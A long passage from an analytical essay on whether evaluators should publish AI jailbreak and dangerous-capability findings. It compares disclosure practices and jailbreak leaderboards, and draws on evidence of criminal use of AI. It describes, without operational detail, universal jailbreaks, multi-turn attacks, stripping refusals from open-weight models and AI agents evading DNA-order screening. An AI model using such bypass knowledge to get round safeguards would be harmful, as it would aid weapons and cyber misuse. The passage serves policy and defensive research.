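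In *Proprietary problems*, Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 models. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74 percent with single messages to 24.68 percent in longer conversations, about what ten independent attempts would give. Against Amazon's Nova Lite it fell by almost 35 percentage points, although extra independent attempts can never lower the chance of success. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, with the longer-conversation rate higher for some and lower for others. Neither a buyer nor an attacker can therefore predict the success rate in a long conversation from the single-message rate.

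Bans also reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the company running the model bans an account after one failed attempt in ten, on average. If each attempt has a 4 percent chance of succeeding, the attacker's chance of getting through before he is banned is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1), or about 29 percent, even if he is willing to keep trying indefinitely. With five accounts, his chance rises to 82 percent. The ease of opening new accounts may therefore matter more than the bypass rate, and a test run on an account exempt from bans doesn't measure how easy that is.

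Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a bypass. Maple and colleagues note that some studies count any answer that isn't a refusal, while others count only answers that serve the harmful purpose. Answers that get past the safeguards can also be wrong. If one in five of them is correct and usable, a 4 percent bypass rate means that 0.8 percent of attempts produce a useful answer, and 50 independent attempts have a 33 percent chance of producing at least one.

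### Kerckhoffs's principle and the role of patching

People who favour full publication can cite a rule from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military communication in the 19th century, held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Ciphers can meet this standard because their users need to keep only a key secret and can change it if it leaks. If AI safeguards also met this standard, evaluators could publish everything they learned about them.

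AI safeguards do not meet this standard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak, meaning a bypass that works on a wide range of harmful requests to a given model, in every system they have tested. Safeguards also have nothing like a key, because their secrets are the design of the filters and the list of known weaknesses, which a developer cannot quickly replace.

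Kerckhoffs's principle is still good advice for developers, who should assume that attackers will learn how their filters work, but it does not oblige evaluators to publish a working method of bypassing safeguards. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) distinguishes relying mainly on secrecy, which Kerckhoffs warned against, from using secrecy as one protection among many. It adds that security by transparency does not require disclosing every detail. An evaluator can therefore accept the principle and still withhold a bypass until the developer has fixed it.

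How well the principle fits also depends on who runs the model. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), which disputes the principle, interprets it as requiring a system to withstand "unhindered probing". A company that hosts a model on its own computers can hinder probing, because it sees the attempts and can ban the account or change the filter. A developer cannot hinder probing of an open-weight model, because an attacker can study it on his own machine for as long as he likes. Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy has the whole system is then literally true, and current safeguards do badly. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off its filters, and that the developer cannot patch copies people already have.

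For hosted models, the case for waiting depends on how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google has taken the opposite view, that such repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They may be talking about different repairs. Blocking one known approach can be quick, but the underlying weakness may remain and a related approach may still work. Evaluators therefore have some reason to describe the method only in general terms, even after a patch.

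Suppose ten people a week would misuse a published bypass and the developer needs two weeks to block it. Publishing at once would lead to about 20 cases of misuse, and publishing after the fix would lead to almost none. If the same bypass worked on an open-weight model that people used for two years, a two-week delay would cut the total only from about 1,040 cases to 1,020. Because no fix is coming in that case, evaluators have to decide whether to publish the method at all. Publishing it would add little, though, for anyone skilled enough to remove the model's refusals altogether.

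Developers of open-weight models may do better with a safeguard applied before release, such as filtering hazardous material out of the training data. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals then gains less, because the model has learned less of that material. In October 2026, AISI reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that its effects might not survive further training.

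Developers also need a way to receive reports of flaws before they can patch them. In August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran reward programmes for weapons-related findings, but participants had to sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, in Anthropic's case even after a fix. Anthropic's channel for cyber findings was more open and let researchers publish once they had agreed the timing with the company. Barton-Cooper also describes emailing Elon Musk's AI company in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and receiving only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so both authors have a personal interest in better channels. Even so, a researcher who gets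 no answer has to choose between staying silent and publishing a flaw that still works.

### How three publishers drew the line

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI published in December 2025, gives the time experts needed to bypass safeguards but does not name the models. AISI's testers attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second's took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the testers had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The two attacks worked about equally well. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop an attack like the second.

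An attacker can learn from these figures that a skilled person can probably break a well-defended system in a day, but not which system fell in 10 minutes or how. Policymakers can learn that investment in safeguards can make a large difference, though the evidence comes from only two systems in one of the best-defended areas. The UK AI Security Institute warns that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse testers measure. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the aim as a clear picture of what leading systems can and cannot do. Results for unnamed models are enough for that, but they don't help a hospital or bank choose a product.

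The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark of October 2026 names its eight models, all open-weight. Maple and colleagues sent each model 264 harmful requests, first plainly and then in versions altered to get past safeguards. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent. For weapons of mass harm, it rose from 3.65 percent to 17.85 percent, one of the largest increases. The 3.65 percent figure represents only seven unsafe answers out of 192, since each of the eight models received 24 plain requests about these weapons.

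MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade and how much its rate of safe answers changes under attack. It reports results for each kind of harm and category of attack only as averages across all models, so a reader cannot look up which model is weakest on weapons. It withholds the altered requests and the code, but keeps complete records for authorised auditors and researchers. One member organisation has reviewed how MLCommons carried out the attacks.

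Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical harm. In the formula for added harm, this makes the decision depend mostly on L, the loss from one successful attack. The rule is cautious, and reasonable for weapons, where L is enormous and nobody knows the other numbers well. They also asked whether attackers lack information or materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are. These questions are close to the second and third premises of the argument for withholding. They expect averages to remain the most detailed weapons results they publish.

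Accuracy was another reason for holding back. An AI judge graded the answers, and when Maple and colleagues checked it against human graders, it had passed 16.4 percent of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9 percent of all answers even if every one were safe, but the benchmark reports 18.65 percent. The judge must therefore have flagged a smaller share of safe answers in the full test than in the human-graded sample, perhaps because the full test contained more plain refusals. The true bypass rate could be well above or below the published one. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise, and plan to publish each model's results by kind of harm only when they can give margins of error, with weapons the likely exception.

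The third case concerns a safeguard outside the AI model. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that this software could miss hazardous proteins redesigned by AI tools. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team began in late 2023, worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others for 10 months, and delayed public disclosure until the companies had widely adopted a patch. Microsoft Research lists a first public paper on the work in December 2024.

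The researchers disclosed the class of weakness but withheld the data and code that would have made it easy to exploit. Some of the government, biosecurity and policy experts they consulted had wanted full openness so that other scientists could repeat the work, while others urged restraint. Scientists can now apply for the withheld material through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, by giving their identity, employer and purpose. A committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. The rules allow material to be released once it is no longer dangerous. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

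The patch seems to have worked well. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four patched screening tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on the old ones. They again withheld the data through IBBIS and warned that better design tools could eventually defeat this kind of screening.

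This case was unusually favourable to coordinated disclosure. The researchers could privately contact the main makers of screening software, who had a fix they could install without the public doing anything. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on many AI models may have to contact a dozen developers, some of whom offer no way to report it, and nobody can patch the open-weight copies.

### Ranking models by their safeguards

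Buyers and regulators have a strong claim to see bypass rates, because they cannot judge a safeguard from the developer's assurance that it is robust or from the model's ability. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in ability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that when evaluators disclose almost nothing, outsiders cannot assess the quality of the review and developers face no public pressure to fix serious problems.

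Several groups now publish comparisons for this reason. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index meant to help users and decision-makers choose models, based partly on whether refusals hold up under common attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) ranks four named models by what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. Finding one for the weakest model cost $58. FAR.AI found none for the strongest two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI argues that governments could use such results in deciding what to buy, and that developers of weaker models could catch up by using defences their competitors already use.

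An attacker can use the ranking to find the weakest model, as with any table of named models. FAR.AI expects an attacker to try other models when one refuses, so that everyone's security depends on the weakest models within reach. The ranking may not save him much money, because two of the four models broke for less than $300. If he tried the four in random order and gave up on each strong model after spending $300, he would waste about $200 on average before reaching a weak one. But he would also risk a ban or a report to the police each time he attacked a well-monitored model, and the ranking lets him avoid those models. FAR.AI's prices also assume the use of its own automated tools, so the ranking would probably save more money for an attacker without them.

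The public version of FAR.AI's full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), omits operational details, but governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request them. FAR.AI did publish a separate price for getting cyber help from the weakest model in its ranking, and Gray Swan lists chemical and biological results model by model. MLCommons withholds this kind of detail. None of these publishers has shown that its policy leads to more repairs or less misuse than the others' policies.

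A standard measure of severity could let evaluators tell the public more without describing a method. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed grading jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how often researchers find jailbreaks in each model, how severe these are and how long developers take to fix them. The time to fix is especially useful to buyers, because AISI found a vulnerability in every system it tested and developers differ in how fast they respond. Attackers gain little from this information once the vulnerabilities are fixed, though they would learn which developers are slow.

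Evaluators could also publish a list of the models that meet a minimum standard and leave out the prices. A government buyer could require a model from the list, and an attacker would not know whether a missing model had failed or was never tested. This would work poorly when there are only a few leading models, because it would be easy to notice which ones were missing. It would also put less pressure on a developer than a published price of $58.

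## Whether malicious actors use published AI research

The third premise of the argument for withholding is that some capable attackers will find a report and use it. Attackers rarely say what they have read, so researchers have to infer it from what criminals write to one another, the files attackers leave behind, and what happens to software flaws after someone publishes a way to exploit them.

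### What cybercriminals discuss

The broadest evidence comes from online forums where people trade stolen accounts, fraud schemes and hacking tools. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages covering over 15 years. They searched it for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 matching threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

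Two researchers read 3,203 of the threads. They picked 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a statistical model had identified. A small AI model had labelled the other 2,603 as about coding or hacking with AI. One researcher then read more than 20,000 further discussions. The threads chosen by the AI model were longer and more detailed, but about a fifth were irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues concluded that without the random samples, the AI-selected threads would have given a wholly misleading picture of what forum users do with AI.

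Hughes and colleagues found much interest in AI on the forums but little successful use. Many people asked for free access to chatbots advertised as made for crime, but there were few accounts of anyone achieving anything with them. People who said they had developed one of these chatbots admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Novices got more from ready-made scripts, which circulate widely on the forums, than from AI. Skilled users saved time on ordinary programming, such as debugging, but had to spend some of that time checking the AI's code. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw. AI made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which criminals had already largely automated.

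From late 2024, forum users also complained that ways to bypass leading models' safeguards were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, where old bypasses keep working, but found them slower and less useful. A report published months after a test would therefore seldom give these users a working bypass for a hosted model.

A 2025 analysis of 7 million discussions on 18 forums also suggested that attackers may prefer easy toolkits to the techniques in research papers. If so, a report that describes a method without supplying a tool is of little use to most people on these forums.

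Hughes and colleagues noticed that forum users' discussions of new kinds of attack, such as fraud with faked video, were mostly about stories from the cybersecurity press. Forum users seem to learn about AI research mainly from the news, so a striking headline is much more likely to reach them than a method described in an appendix. This is only indirect evidence about evaluation reports, because the researchers did not set out to trace what forum users read.

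### The forums after the announcements of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It then held 175,290 threads, and they read 575 of them to see what had changed in the first half of the year.

The main change began in January, when forum users started adopting Claude for programming on a large scale. This was too early to be a reaction to Mythos Preview. Hughes and colleagues link it to updated Claude models that ordinary programmers were also adopting at the time, so the criminals were probably following a popular product. Novices still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Other users announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that they could not make money from them. AI agents mostly took over dull administrative work. Hughes and colleagues found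 no evidence up to mid-2026 that AI had seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime, and they do not connect any change with a capability announcement.

The later sample is weaker than the first. At least 548 of the 575 threads came from the AI labelling that had earlier overrepresented talk about coding. Some of the apparent change in January could therefore come from the method, although threads mentioning Claude also increased quickly in early 2026. The researchers also did not compare the weeks before and after any particular announcement, and most criminals could not have tried Mythos Preview anyway.

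The security company Sophos reports in *AI in the underground* that established members of criminal forums discussed the Mythos announcement. Some were sceptical, while many speculated about what AI might do for them. One forum's administrator posted a story about an attacker who had used Claude against Mexican government networks, which set off further discussion. Another user shared a free AI assistant for penetration testers and encouraged others to explore malicious uses of legitimate AI tools.

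Some criminals notice capability announcements and free security tools. But they were already on criminal forums, so their interest is evidence about u, the share of existing groups that use what they read, not about M, the number of groups drawn in. Even for u, the evidence is fairly weak, because Sophos had not verified many of the claims and notes that people often talk up AI to market themselves.

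### What attackers' own files show

The files on people's computers are harder to fake than their forum posts, where they may boast, joke or keep quiet about their best methods. In 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, analysed logs of attackers' requests to AI models, along with the code and instructions stored beside them. It chose its cases to show the range of what it had found, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of use is.

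One of these cases comes close to what the third premise describes. An operator, probably French-speaking, collected public research on a flaw in widely used web software and used an AI model to expand public demonstration code into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. The target list had 9,180 entries, and the operator's files contained data that appeared to come from 54 of them. Talos judged the operator to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer who was better at running an intrusion than at developing one, and saw no sign of original research. However, the published research was about a flaw in ordinary software rather than an AI model's capabilities, and it came with working code.

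In another case, an operator had an AI assistant download and adapt attack code for a supposedly new flaw in web server software. The code seemed to crash the server but never gave the operator control of it. A third operator, who understood little about programming, used AI to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model supplied the basic tool before it began to object. After that, the operator had to keep arguing with it to get repairs and improvements.

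Talos and Hughes and colleagues agree that AI helps skilled criminals much more than novices. But Talos says safeguards gave little protection, while Hughes and colleagues say they caused real difficulty. This may be because they observed different people. Talos studied attackers who had progressed far enough to leave a substantial record of their work, and at least one switched to an unrestricted model after a refusal. Many of the people on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied were asking for help because they were stuck.

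Both groups also have possible sources of bias. Cisco sells protection against attacks, and Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major trends. Hughes and colleagues open their own paper by sharply criticizing hype about AI risk, and this view may have affected how they interpreted ambiguous threads.

### How research reaches criminals

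Hughes and colleagues give the best argument for the third premise. Drawing on earlier research, they write that new classes of software flaw and advanced attack techniques rarely if ever originate in the criminal underground, which lacks the money, skills and organisation for research. Most come from academics, security companies and government agencies. Criminals are better at adapting mature technology and building a business around it. Much of what they use may therefore have begun as legitimate research, even if hardly any of them read the original paper.

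This affects how to count a report's users. Suppose there are 200 criminal groups and only one reads the report, so u is 0.5 percent. If that group turns the idea into a tool and shares it with 19 others, u rises to 10 percent. A researcher who searched the forums for the report's title would miss those 19 groups, because they have never heard of it. Criminals do repackage other people's AI systems in this way. Hughes and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that 212 criminal AI services ran on only eight underlying systems.

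Malicious actors probably never use most published research. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Rowhammer, a complex attack on computer memory that rarely appears in real cybercrime. A technique that works for experienced researchers in a well-equipped laboratory may be too unreliable for a criminal, or may cost more than an old script that already works.

Criminals can quickly take an interest in a published tool. In 2025, Mohammad Osama released HexStrike AI, a free tool he developed to connect AI models to about 150 security tools. He told iTnews, in *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, that he wanted to give defenders and researchers the speed that attackers were beginning to acquire. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) reports that within hours of the release, people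 on the dark web were discussing how to use it against recently discovered flaws, and some claimed that it made attacks faster.

The evidence that HexStrike helped anyone is mostly such discussions and attackers' own claims. However, *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of a criminal market, found that attack packages were more likely to turn up in real attacks if they generated more activity among buyers and sellers. The discussions of HexStrike are therefore some evidence that attackers went on to use it, but they don't establish that anyone did.

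Investigators can sometimes confirm that an intruder used a published security tool. In early 2026, Cisco Talos described an attacker who used a free program, common among security professionals, to search thousands of a victim's code repositories for passwords and other secrets. The program did not involve AI, but the case shows why attackers' use of tools is easier to study than their use of reports, since running a program on a victim's systems can leave traces there and reading a PDF does not.

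The HexStrike episode is also better evidence about publishing tools than about publishing findings. Findings at most give somebody the idea for a tool, as GPT-4's system card did for the programmer who wrote Auto-GPT.

### The PromptLock mistake

In August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware is malicious software that typically locks a victim's files until the victim pays. PromptLock used a small version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, to write malicious code as it ran. ESET found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

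Researchers at New York University built PromptLock as a prototype to test whether an AI model could run a ransomware attack from beginning to end (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025, *Ransomware 3.0*). Md Raz, the lead author, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing (*NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*). The researchers had not clearly marked it as academic work, according to iTnews (*Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*). ESET corrected its article on 3 September but still described the samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

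ESET said that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work, but iTnews reported that ESET had taken it for functional ransomware made by malicious actors. Raz thought the story had spread so widely because people presented PromptLock as something found in the wild, and he was pleased that it got people talking about defences. PromptLock was a doctoral student's project, so a count of criminal uses of AI based on that August's headlines would have wrongly included it.

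The episode also shows how hard it would be to prove that an attacker had learned from a particular paper. If criminals released a similar program a year later, they might have read *Ransomware 3.0*, copied the program itself, or had the same fairly obvious idea. Investigators could not tell which from the similarity alone and would need more specific evidence, such as a distinctive error in both programs. The New York team withheld many of its scripts and prompts for fear of misuse, but this gave only partial protection because outsiders had already obtained the prototype.

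The opposite mistake, overlooking AI or published research that an attacker did use, is probably more common. Cisco Talos has noted that it is usually impossible to tell from finished malware how much AI contributed to it. An attacker may have relied heavily on AI, or on published research about AI, without leaving any sign of it in the program.

### What happens after someone publishes attack code

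Software security has a longer record to learn from. Researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish exploits, which are programs or methods that take advantage of a flaw. They can compare publication dates with attack dates.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) provides the figures most favourable to withholding. It covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and uses data from nearly 500 organisations. Exploit code was public for 6.5 percent of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent fell into both groups. Attackers had therefore exploited 20 percent of the flaws with public code, compared with about 2.6 percent of the rest. Among exploited flaws, attack activity was nearly 15 times as high for those with public code.

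Timing also seemed to matter. Attacks began 98 days earlier on average when exploit code for a flaw came out before the patch. The Cyentia Institute found that organisations took 63 days on average to fix such flaws and 53 days to fix others, although people who publish early often argue that the pressure speeds up fixes.

These comparisons do not show that publication caused the attacks. Researchers and criminals are both drawn to serious flaws in popular software, so criminals would probably exploit these flaws more often even if nobody published code for them. Publication may also make attacks easier to detect. As Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* explains, security companies can use published code to write detection rules sooner. If attackers exploit two flaws 1,000 times each, and defenders detect half the attacks on one but only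 a twentieth of the attacks on the other, the first flaw will appear to have been exploited ten times as often.

Attackers also often do not need public code. In the Cyentia figures, about 65 percent of the exploited flaws had none. Some of those attackers presumably had private code, while others needed no code at all, as Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* points out.

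Attack dates can also be unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tried to reconstruct the history of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, and had a record of public exploit code for 36 percent of them. They found that one data collector had been recording the publication of exploit code as an attack, which had produced 40 percent of the attack dates in their first measurement. Using those dates to measure how soon attacks follow publication would often have meant comparing a date with itself. Even after the correction, 1,041 attack dates fell on days when a catalogue had listed or imported a batch of flaws, often years after the attacks began.

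Comparing attacks on the same flaws before and after disclosure avoids the problem that some flaws are more serious than others. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise a study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. This is strong evidence that disclosure can spread an attack from a few groups to many, at least in the worst cases.

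But more disclosure does not always lead to more attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own and open-source software. These companies more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology companies without access. The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to other large non-Chinese companies, although it should have risen if every disclosure helped attackers equally.

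Attackers initially exploited 1.4 percent of the companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. Mosk treats the fall as suggestive, since exploitation is rare and only 13 companies in the study had access to Mythos Preview. The model was probably finding flaws that attackers had not yet discovered. The companies also kept fixing reported flaws as quickly as before, so attackers had no extra time to exploit them.

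These results are consistent if the harm depends on what people publish and when. Working exploit code for an unpatched flaw can save an attacker most of the work, while a notice about a flaw that the company has fixed helps only against people who haven't installed the fix. In an evaluation report, the nearest equivalents to such exploit code are a working attack agent and a tested bypass for a safeguard that the developer has not repaired. The exploit studies give evaluators good reason to withhold those, but much less reason to withhold a score or a general account of what a model did, because readers cannot run either one.

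AI may weaken this distinction, because a capable model can turn a description into a program. The French-speaking operator in the Talos analysis started with working demonstration code and used AI to extend it. As models improve, more criminals will be able to start with the written research alone.

### Attackers who leave no trace

Open forums mostly attract people who want to learn, sell or show off. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see invitation-only groups or criminals who communicate privately, and that some communities may have moved to other platforms. They argue that if AI had produced a breakthrough for criminals, guides and tools for sale would have appeared on the forums. This inference is reasonable for small-time criminals, who like to sell what they know, but the absence of guides and tools is almost no evidence about intelligence agencies, which have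 no reason to sell them.

How much we learn from a study that finds nothing therefore depends on who might be using the report. Suppose we think there is a 30 percent chance that some novice criminals have used a certain report, and that if they had, a forum study would find evidence of it 80 percent of the time. If the study finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8 percent. If the possible users are instead careful professionals whom the study would detect only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 28 percent.

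AI companies' records can include people whom forum researchers miss because they never post, though not those who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed a year of Anthropic's investigations into attackers who used AI, and classified the attackers' actions using a standard list of techniques. Companies could also use their records to test the third premise more directly, by checking whether users they had banned for malicious activity had pasted in passages from evaluation reports or asked a model to reproduce a published method.

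There are too few attackers in biology for this kind of research. Al-Zawahiri's message about Western warnings is a rare case in which someone planning a biological weapon named what had influenced him, and he named public statements, not technical research. Suppose five groups seriously attempt a biological attack in a decade, and each has a 20 percent chance of using a published AI evaluation. There would still be a 33 percent chance that none of them used one, and investigators might easily miss a group that did.

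The forum studies justify a low estimate of u for ordinary cybercrime when a report contains no tools or working code. Evaluators have almost no data on states and biological attackers, so they must rely on their own judgment. The lack of a known case is a poor reason to set u at zero, since L may be thousands of deaths in a biological attack.

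## What defenders and policymakers gain from publication

The fourth premise of the argument for withholding is that publication does more harm than good, and that a less detailed report would keep most of the benefit. How much of the benefit it would keep depends on who uses a finding and how much detail they need.

### How much detail each reader needs

| Reader | Use of a finding | Detail needed | Can evaluators tell them privately? |
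|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Repairing a safeguard | The exact method that got past it | Yes |
| Other evaluators | Building better tests, comparing results | Definitions, numbers of people, scoring; sometimes tasks or transcripts | Only those the evaluators already know |
| Operators of hospitals, networks, DNA companies | Preparing for attacks | Kind of attack, likely timing, systems affected | Rarely, because there are too many |
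| Legislators | Justifying a rule | The result and the strength of the evidence | Yes, but they can't cite it in public |
| The public | Judging claims about danger | The result, its uncertainty and who ran the test | No |

Few people need the most hazardous details. For example, someone who finds a way past a filter can report it privately to the company that runs the filter.

To help decide whether to release its new model Beam, the AI company Reflection gave novices five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. An expert then scored the plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small, covered only one virus and did not produce statistically significant results, and that it was only one input to the company's decision. Readers need these facts to see how weak the trial's evidence is, and publishing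 them does not help attackers.

Other evaluators need more. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes tasks that test whether AI agents can combine biology with software, and major AI companies now use them. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, complain that uplift studies are hard to compare because they differ in whom they count as a non-expert, what the control group may use and how experts score the plans. The team came from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, which also wrote the scoring guide for Reflection's trial. A contractor can thus take a sensitive scoring guide from one company to another without publishing it, but this doesn't help a university researcher who has no contract with any of them.

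Operators mostly need to know what to protect and by when, and seldom need to know how evaluators obtained a result. Telling them what to protect and by when can be revealing in itself, as the cryptography warning of December 2026 showed.

People who argue for new rules also make their case with little detail. In August 2026 the research organisation RAND proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). The proposal's lead author, Steph Guerra, suggested giving only legitimate scientists access to the riskiest biological data. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) then cited scientists' recent use of AI to produce new viruses as a reason to build several layers of defence. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Céline Gounder (2026) drew on Anthropic's account of five cases in which scientists had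 used Claude for worrying biological research, and pointed out that Anthropic had blocked the conversations voluntarily and that no law required it to. These arguments depend on what happened, not on how to repeat it, although neither article shows that a published finding has changed a law.

There is better evidence that findings change informed opinion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 skilled forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before and after they learned the results of the 2025 laboratory trial. In that trial, AI did not measurably help novices finish the lab work. Among the 65 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised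 them.

The estimates also moved much closer together. Respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial doesn't explain all of the change. Still, the virologists had expected 40 percent of novices with AI to finish and only 5 percent did, so they had a lot to learn from two percentages.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Whether a finding helps defenders more than attackers depends on more than its level of detail. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane, who later led the 2023 paper on evaluating models for extreme risks, and Allan Dafoe proposed a way to compare how much publishing AI research helps each side. They first consider what each side already knows or would soon discover without publication, then how well each side could understand and apply the knowledge. For defenders, they also ask whether publication would lead more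 people to look for a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had relied too heavily on ideas from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight. There may be no comparable fix if AI makes it easier to deceive people or to design a pathogen.

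For example, *ABC-Bench* reported that AI agents outscored the median human expert on a task that involved evading the screening of DNA orders. Attackers and defenders already had the general idea from the Microsoft team's 2025 paper on such screening. *ABC-Bench* added that a general AI agent can do some of the work. An attacker with access to such an agent might discover this by trying it, while a DNA company might never think to run the test.

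DNA companies are also better placed than attackers to use the finding. They employ people who can update the software, whereas an attacker who gets an order through still needs a laboratory and the skill to use it. However, the fix might not reach every company.

Suppose two groups would attempt this route even without publication, each with a 10 percent chance of getting an order through, so the expected number of successes is 0.2. Publication attracts a third group but prompts the companies to update their software, which cuts each group's chance to 4 percent and the expected number to 0.12. But if the groups can find a company that has not updated, their chance stays at 10 percent and the expected number rises to 0.3. Telling the companies privately would be best if the evaluators could reach all of them, because the chance would fall to 4 percent without attracting the third group, and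 the expected number would be 0.08.

The framework covers only misuse and leaves out other benefits of publication, such as better science and a public that can check companies' claims. A finding that helps attackers slightly more than defenders may therefore still be worth publishing.

### The dispute over biological risk

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., December 2024) examined whether published evidence justified the alarm about AI and biological weapons. Governments were already acting on that alarm. A 2023 White House order, for example, set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns and that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate threat. Several of them worked for AI developers, which would have to pay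 to comply with new rules, but readers can easily check their interpretation against the published evidence.

For chatbots, that evidence consisted of four studies. In the first, about a dozen students used chatbots to plan an attack, with no comparison group. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit over using the internet alone. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't give the number of participants or enough information to judge whether the result was significant.

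This evidence gave little support for either alarm or reassurance. Gupta and colleagues note that RAND's participants worked in only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. A study of that size could detect only a very large effect. Anthropic's was the only controlled study to suggest a benefit, but its result counted for little because the company had left out basic facts, such as the number of participants. That number would not have helped an attacker, so omitting it weakened the public evidence without making anyone safer.

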